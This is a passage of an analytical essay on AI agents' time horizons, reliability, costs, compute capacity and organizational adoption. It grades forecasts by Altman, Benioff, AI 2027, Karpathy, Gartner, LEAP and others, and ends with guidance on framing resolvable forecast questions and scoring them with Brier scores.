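| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 70 minutes |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

GPT-5's measured horizons fit a declining risk better than a constant one. Its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes in 2025, and tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives its 80% horizon as 25 minutes. A constant risk predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, while a declining risk predicts 21 minutes.

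Nobody has measured a 99% horizon. METR says that measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could spoil the result. Estimates depend heavily on the choice of curve. Hamilton's curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's does, though METR's fits the data slightly better. Ord slightly prefers Hamilton's curve but concludes that such horizons are "deeply uncertain".

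Suppose the calendar assistant does 100 five-minute tasks a day and has a generous 27-hour horizon for this kind of work. With a constant risk, it would make about one mistake every five days. With k = 0.6, it would make about two a day, even though its score on METR's graph would be the same. In the first case, a weekly check would probably be enough, but in the second, someone would need to look over its work every evening.

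Growth would eventually close this gap. METR found similar trends at 50% and 80% success rates and expects the same at higher ones. If the 99% horizon also doubles every 3.6 months, it would rise from 1.4 minutes to 23 in about 15 months, so the disagreement about the curve amounts to a delay of that length.

An average success rate doesn't show which tasks an agent can complete reliably. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. (Zhao showed that this kind of mixture can look like a declining risk.) Such an agent could work alone on the third it always completes, if its user could tell beforehand which tasks those were. Knowing where it fails might therefore be more useful to her than a somewhat higher average.

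Evidence from real work is less encouraging. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of agents. For matched models, the estimates based on METR's graph are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The paper also cites a reconstruction of the frontier on September 1 that gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These last two ratios imply that agents can do tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with 80% reliability. (The 26.7 hours is close to METR's 27 hours only by coincidence, because METR's figure is for 50% success.)

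One weakness of the comparison is that the larger numbers are other people's estimates from Epoch AI's index of general capability, not METR's measurements, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. Naam also responds to critics who point out that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, which would greatly shorten the 80% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of three hours and a constant risk of failure should have an 80% horizon of 58 minutes. If 15% of its tasks are impossible, perhaps because the request is too vague, it has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which shortens that horizon to 16 minutes. If more than 20% are impossible, it has no 80% horizon.

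But impossible tasks are part of real work, and a good employee asks what a vague request means before starting on it, so the lower figure may be the right one for deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised. Naam's more serious claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's graph predict. A constant 33-fold gap would amount to a delay of about 18 months at METR's pace, but with this slower growth the delay would be getting longer. Four months at one company is a short record for such a conclusion, and he had little comparable data from Anthropic.

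### Cost and chips

An agent that fails half the time has to be paid for twice per success, on average. *Agent Economics* builds an argument on this. A person's cost rises in proportion to the length of the task. An agent's cost per attempt may do the same, but under a constant risk of failure the number of attempts it needs rises exponentially. Beyond some length, the person is therefore cheaper. If c is the agent's cost per hour of human work and h is the person's hourly wage, the agent is cheaper when

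t < T × log₂(h/c).

An agent that costs a tenth as much as a person is the better buy for tasks up to 3.3 times as long as its horizon. Cutting its price by another factor of ten raises that limit to only 6.6 times its horizon, so on this argument reliability matters far more than price.

But the sharp limit depends on Ord's first model. With k = 0.6, the same two prices give limits of 7.4 and 23 horizons, so cheap agents could compete on much longer tasks. The calculation also assumes that another attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which is wrong for tasks an agent always fails, where retrying wastes money.

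The larger omission is the cost of checking the agent's work. Suppose a task takes a person eight hours at $50 an hour, and an agent completes it half the time for $20 per attempt. If the person needs an hour to check each attempt, a correct result costs $140 on average ($70 per attempt, twice), well below the $400 for doing the task by hand. If checking takes four hours, a correct result costs $440. The agent itself accounts for only $40 of each total. Agents are therefore most affordable where their results are cheap to check, which is also where they perform best.

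The price of computing still limits some uses of agents. The $23,000 a day that some OpenAI researchers spend on agents may be reasonable for a company racing to build better models, but few people would pay even $230 a day to have an agent answer their email.

Wide deployment also requires enough chips. Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips. Epoch AI expects the pace to slow. At the current pace METR measures, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year. If the computing an agent uses rose in proportion to the length of its task, the world's chips could run fewer than half as many of the longest tasks agents can do as they could a year earlier (4.6/10).

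Agents also get more efficient, which has the opposite effect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a 72.6% success rate on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Dividing the time by the success rate gives 55 minutes per completed task for the new model and 114 for the old one. These are simulated running times rather than prices, but they suggest that one generation of models can halve the time needed for the same work.

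A chip shortage is therefore unlikely to stop people from widely using agents for short, valuable tasks. It would be more noticeable if millions of people wanted agents that ran all day, because each agent would keep using computing power even when it had nothing important to do.

### Organizations

The last premise is about how people and organizations change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability.

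Even a careful, willing organization can fall far behind a technology that improves this fast. Suppose a company reviews its email assistant's permissions every January and installs every new model on release. At tenfold growth a year, by the next review the assistant will be running a model with ten times the horizon of the one its managers last assessed. Monthly reviews would help, but someone has to run the tests, and the company may also need to change who is responsible for mistakes, what its insurance covers and how its staff spend their time.

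The opposing view is that agents will spread even if some organizations are slow to adopt them. A new firm could build its work around agents from the start and undercut an older competitor, whose managers would then have to adopt agents too or lose customers. This would most likely happen first at AI companies, because they own the models, understand the tools and can automate their own research without anyone else's permission.

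In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) count AI as a "superhuman AI researcher" roughly when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best people without AI. In November they forecast that this would probably happen in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress. They had revised their view after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Anthropic had much of the evidence redacted from the published report, so outsiders can't check it.

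OpenAI is a useful case because it has the expertise, enthusiasm and incentive to hand work to agents quickly. In September, it announced that it had built an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its researchers also use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. Although agents now do a large amount of work at OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

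A superhuman AI researcher wouldn't guarantee that agents were widely deployed in other industries. A new airline that used agents for everything would still need aircraft, licenses and landing slots, and a new law firm would still need clients who trusted it and lawyers who could appear in court. New companies can bypass slow organizations most easily where the product is software and the customer can judge it at once, which is where agents already do the most.

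### The main point of dispute

Most of the disagreement today is about how closely tests resemble paid work. Naam and the forecasters he criticizes look at the same rising trend but disagree about whether it shows what agents can do in an office. Kapoor and his co-authors emphasize organizational factors most, but they also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Much of the dispute about reliability is also about how well tests match real work, since agents have an 80% horizon of hours on METR's tasks and perhaps minutes on OpenAI's.

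This also makes it hard to tell how slowly organizations adopt agents. If no model meets Epoch's standard for an employee, a company that refuses to let agents work alone is being sensible, and its caution isn't evidence that institutions hold the technology back. To find such evidence, researchers would have to measure how long companies keep reviewing work that agents already do as well as people. Programming is the closest example of such work, and individual users of Claude Code stopped approving each action as they gained experience. A bank or a hospital might take much longer, but nobody can measure the delay until agents can do more of their work to the required standard.

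## What was predicted and how it turned out

Some predictions about agents were for dates that have now passed. They can concern capability (what agents will be able to do), adoption (how many people will use them, and how freely) or economic effect (how they will affect output, costs and profits). A forecaster can easily be right about one of these and wrong about another.

In a survey about 2025, forecasters expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a leading test of fixing real software bugs, to reach 88% by the end of the year. It reached 81%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). But the leading AI companies' combined sales were about twice what the forecasters had predicted.

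Nardo (2026) writes in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people who forecast AI have done much better on technical progress than on politics, the economy or culture. The essay *What 2026 Looks Like* correctly predicted that language models would become chatbots and then agents, but most of its political and cultural forecasts failed.

Revenue also measures only what the sellers gain. Moore (2026), in *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity*, reports that very few organizations buying AI have reached their goals for productivity and savings. The 3% figure covers all kinds of AI, not just agents, and a company can miss an ambitious goal and still benefit. Still, a forecaster could have been right about heavy spending on AI but wrong about how soon it would pay off.

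### The forecasters and what they sell

Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which sells agents. Marginal Revolution's *The Intelligence Revolution* (2025) quotes his prediction from January 2025. Marc Benioff runs Salesforce, which had just introduced its Agentforce agents when Fortune (2024) reported his target. Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, was running an education company when he made his forecast in October 2025.

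*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own research. Its publisher is a nonprofit that accepts donations, according to AI Futures Project's *About Us*. Gartner and IDC sell technology research and advice. They can profit from both optimistic and pessimistic forecasts, since managers may pay for advice because they fear falling behind or wasting money.

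The table gives the state of each prediction on December 5, 2026.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Due | Evidence so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | the first agents may "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies" | end of 2025 | heavy use in programming, little elsewhere | mostly missed |
| Benioff | "a billion agents with our customers" | end of 2025 | too few deals and too little revenue | almost certainly missed |
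| *AI 2027* | agents are impressive but "in practice unreliable", and personal assistants "struggle to get widespread usage" | end of 2025 | both happened | right |
| *AI 2027* | figures for tests, revenue, computing power and so on | end of 2025 | about 65% of the predicted pace | too fast |
| *AI 2027* | further milestones | end of 2026 | mixed | not yet due |
| Karpathy | this is "the decade of agents" | about 2035 | large gains, but no general substitute for an employee | not yet due |
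| Gartner | 40% of enterprise applications include task-specific agents | end of 2026 | no public count | not yet due |
| Gartner | companies cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects | end of 2027 | 20% of AI projects in one field failed outright | not yet due |
| IDC | 60% of the 2,000 largest companies run most processes "AI-first" | 2029 | 22% of organizations have reached a lower bar | not yet due |

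### OpenAI and Salesforce

Altman wrote that agents "may" join the workforce, which no outcome could strictly disprove. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's product chief, made the more specific prediction that ChatGPT would do things in the real world in 2025, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. A year later, Newport treated the prediction as a failure in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*.

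That is fair for booking hotels and doing paperwork. OpenAI released an agent that could book a trip, but few people used such agents. Altman was wrong about companies in general but roughly right about software companies. By September 2025, Claude Code had annualized revenue of more than $500 million, and AI wrote half of Google's new code that fall.

Sources give different deadlines for Benioff's target. In September 2024, he said Salesforce wanted to reach a billion agents "in the next 12 months", which would mean by September 2025. CFO Dive gives the end of 2025, and others give the end of Salesforce's fiscal year 2026, in January 2026. The end of 2025 is a fair deadline because it allows Benioff three months more than he allowed himself. Salesforce would still have missed the target with the extra month to January 2026.

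By the spring of 2025, Salesforce had made just over 8,000 Agentforce deals, so reaching a billion agents would have required about 125,000 agents per deal. In February 2026, Agentforce was bringing in $800 million a year, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). With a billion agents, that would be 80 cents per agent per year.

A generous definition of an agent would have brought Salesforce closer to its adoption target, but still left it far short. Agentforce had handled about 750,000 requests on the company's own help site by the spring. Even if every request counted as a separate agent, Salesforce would have needed more than 1,300 times as many to reach the target. The product was still a commercial success despite the large miss, with revenue up 169% in a year.

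### *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in early 2026 and found that the quantities it could measure had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, short of the predicted 85%. A leading company reached a valuation of $500 billion in October, not in June as predicted. OpenAI's revenue, at about $20 billion a year, was slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

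The 65% score depends on how the graders combined their results. A simple average of the 15 predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. But seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so the graders averaged within each category first. This lowered their score, which is a good sign because they were grading their own predictions.

Their grade for time horizons is more debatable. METR's horizons at 80% success grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central forecast from the project's model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the project's published graph, which contained an error. Readers in April 2025 saw that graph, so 0.66 is the fairer grade for the public forecast, while 1.04 is a better test of the model behind it.

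The written predictions scored well, partly because some were hard to get wrong. One was that many companies would find ways to use agents in their work. Another was that coding agents would take instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack. The graders doubted that many people used them that way, but counted the prediction as right in spirit because agents had become more autonomous.

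The scenario's milestones for the end of 2026 are easier to check.

| Measure | Milestone for 2026 | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $55 billion | about $20 billion in late 2025 |
| Leading company's valuation | $2.5 trillion | up to $1.4 trillion for Anthropic |
| Speed-up of AI software research due to AI | 1.9 times | perhaps 1.8 times at Anthropic |
| Time horizon at 80% success | about three work weeks (120 hours) | 3 hours 6 minutes in May |

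AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) records that the valuation comes from Anthropic's plan to list its shares. It would have to rise by almost 80% in under four weeks. The time horizon will almost certainly fall short too. Even the 26.7 hours that Naam cites for September, a far more generous estimate than METR's in May, would have to more than quadruple.

The scenario may turn out nearly right about how much AI speeds up research, even if it is far off on the length of tasks AI can do. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic implies a multiplier of about 1.8 for the part due to AI. This matches the scenario's research milestone only loosely, because the estimate covers AI progress as a whole and has a wide range.

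In March, traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, gave a 70% chance that the leading company's revenue for 2026 would reach $45 billion. The scenario's milestone is based on annualized revenue instead, so a company could meet it without reaching the market's threshold. For example, a company whose monthly revenue grows steadily from $2 billion in January to $5 billion in December earns about $42 billion over the year, but its annualized revenue in December is $60 billion, enough to meet the scenario's milestone.

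### Karpathy's decade

Karpathy was reacting to claims that 2025 was the year of agents. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he told Patel that people should think of an agent as an employee or intern they would hire. By that standard, he said, agents "just don't work". Among other things, they couldn't operate a computer well or remember what someone had told them. He expected these problems to take about a decade to fix, an estimate he based on intuition from some 15 years in the field.

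Willison (2025) had accepted 2025 as the year of agents the day before he read the interview with Karpathy. He noticed that Karpathy was using a different definition of "agent". Willison's definition only requires an agent to run tools in a loop to achieve a goal, so both men could be right.

Agents have since become much better at operating computers, but they still mostly don't learn on the job, and no model in Hong's test met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Karpathy's forecast can't be confirmed before 2035, though it could be proved wrong sooner. If companies could hire an agent in place of an intern in 2028, he would have been too pessimistic by seven years. If they still couldn't in 2030, he might be right or too optimistic.

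### Gartner and IDC

In August 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that 40% of enterprise applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%. Later in the announcement, the figure is "up to 40%", which would be correct even if the share were only 6%. Two months earlier, Gartner (2025) had predicted that 33% of enterprise software would include agentic AI by 2028. Together, the forecasts imply that the share would fall from 40% to 33%, unless "agentic AI" is a stricter category than "task-specific agents".

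The August forecast excludes assistants that depend on human input. An accounting program that drafts a payment reminder when a clerk asks for one has an assistant, while a program that detects an overdue invoice, then writes and sends the reminder itself, has an agent. To grade the forecast, someone would have to go through a list of enterprise applications and check which ones have agents in this sense. Counting product announcements would give too high a figure, because many vendors relabel older products as agents. Gartner estimated in June 2025 that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agentic AI really did.

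Its other forecast, that companies will cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027, could come true even if agents are widely deployed. For example, a company could start ten projects, cancel five and still have five agents at work. The forecast also leaves open whether projects that began after June 2025 count.

The closest evidence so far is a Gartner (2026) survey of 782 managers who run companies' computer systems. It found that 28% of AI projects in their field fully succeeded and 20% failed outright. If companies eventually cancelled two in five of the rest, about 41% of all the projects would have failed or been cancelled. However, the survey covered AI projects of all kinds, and agent projects could do better or worse.

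Whether IDC's forecast for 2029 comes true depends on what "AI-first" means. Gartner found that 22% of organizations had either spread AI across several business units or adopted an AI-first approach. A company can use AI in several units while people still run most of its processes, so probably fewer than 22% would meet IDC's standard today. Gartner's sample also isn't limited to the world's 2,000 largest companies, which may be ahead of others because they have more money or behind because they have more old software to replace.

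### Panels and markets

One advantage of group forecasts is that most participants have nothing to sell. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy.

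The table below combines LEAP's results with those of two public forecasting sites. The ranges run from the 25th to the 75th percentile. Manifold's medians and ranges are interpolated from the odds on each band of outcomes.

| Question | Who | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | LEAP experts | 3.4 hours | – |
| | LEAP superforecasters | 3.5 hours | – |
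| Year when that horizon reaches 8 hours | LEAP experts | 2030 | – |
| | LEAP superforecasters | 2028 | – |
| Share of US work hours with help from generative AI, 2027 | LEAP experts | 8% | – |
| | Manifold | 10% | 6% to 16% |
| The same share, 2030 | LEAP experts | 18% | – |
| | Manifold | 24% | 13% to 45% |
| Year of artificial general intelligence, if before 2100 | LEAP experts | 2050 | 2039 to 2065 |
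| First model able to replicate itself without help | Metaculus | November 2026 | December 2025 to October 2027 |

AI models almost reached LEAP's end-of-year forecast for time horizons while the survey was still open. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

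At METR's latest pace, that horizon would have reached eight hours around October 2026, four years before the experts' median of 2030. The 2026 date is only an extrapolation, but progress would have to slow very sharply for 2030 to be a good estimate.

The forecasts of work hours may prove more accurate, but they aren't forecasts about agents. Manifold's two questions, *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?* and *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, use LEAP's wording, which counts any help from generative AI. An hour with a chatbot that suggests phrasing counts as much as an hour in which an agent does everything, so the share could reach 18% without any agent acting on its own.

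LEAP's definition of artificial general intelligence is much more demanding than Karpathy's idea of an intern. It requires a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mostly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The experts' median forecast of 2050 is therefore compatible with Karpathy's estimate of a decade.

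The weakest forecast in the table is Metaculus' *Date of the first AI model capable of autonomous self-replication* (2024). It had only two forecasters, so its range reflects only their uncertainty, and it concerns what a model could do, not how people use it. Metaculus has also turned milestones from *AI 2027* into a series of questions, announced in ChristianWilliams' *Forecast AI 2027* (2025), so people who had no part in writing the scenario can estimate dates and probabilities for them.

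LEAP sometimes asks forecasters what share of its panelists will later agree that something has happened. A forecaster who answers 25% may be sure that the event won't happen but expect a quarter of the panel to be mistaken, so her answer isn't necessarily her estimate of the event's probability. According to the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after readers pointed out an error involving this kind of question.

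### Turning a slogan into a question

The State of AI Report, an annual review, predicted that a major retailer would attribute more than 5% of its online sales to checkouts by agents. State of AI Report's *Will AI Agents Do Your Shopping?* concludes that this has not happened, although agents "influenced" about 20% of online holiday spending worldwide in 2025. A prediction that agents would influence, rather than complete, 5% of sales would have been right.

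"Agents will be everywhere by 2028" has no such verb, or anything else that could settle it. It needs at least five additions:

| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Population | US companies with at least 250 employees |
| Autonomy level | L2 or higher in one version, L4 or higher in the other |
| Threshold | at least half of the companies used such an agent every week in November 2028 |
| Source | a random-sample survey by a government statistics office or, if there is none, by a research body named in advance |
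| Date | the answer as of December 31, 2028 |

Managers don't think in terms of L2 and L4, so the survey questions should be about facts. The L2 question could be whether employees worked with software that helped plan a task and carried out some of the steps. The L4 question could be whether software planned and finished whole tasks while people only approved certain actions. A company whose email assistant drafts replies for employees to rewrite would answer yes only to the L2 question. It would answer yes to both if the assistant replied to customers by itself and needed approval only before giving a refund.

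An older survey suggests that the answers for L2 and L4 could be very different. In May and June 2025, Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 managers of business software at organizations with at least 250 full-time employees. It found that 75% were piloting, deploying or using some form of agent, but only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying agents that need no human oversight. Neither figure answers the question directly, because the 75% includes pilots and agents without oversight are closer to L5 than to L4. Still, the L2 version looks very likely to come true by the end of 2028, while the L4 version could go either way.

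The threshold matters as much as the level. Suppose the survey covers 1,000 companies:

| Version | Companies that qualify (invented) | Are agents "everywhere"? |
|---|---|---|
| L2 or higher, for any task | 820 | yes |
| L4 or higher, for any task | 430 | no |
| L4 or higher, for most customer email | 60 | no |

Gartner also predicts that agentic AI will make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions autonomously by 2028. Counting decisions instead of companies creates another problem, because trivial decisions count as much as important ones. If an employee makes 50 decisions a day, including all the important ones, and the filing assistant sorts 100 messages for her, software already makes two-thirds of the decisions.

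A forecast needs a probability as well as a good question. The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. A 48% hit rate would be poor for safe predictions and excellent for bold ones, and without probabilities readers can't tell how bold these were.

The Brier score, a common way to grade a probability, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives the L2 version 90% and the L4 version 40%, and another is certain that agents will be everywhere and gives both 100%. If only the L2 version comes true, the first forecaster scores 0.01 and 0.16, for an average of 0.085, and the second scores 0 and 1, for an average of 0.5.
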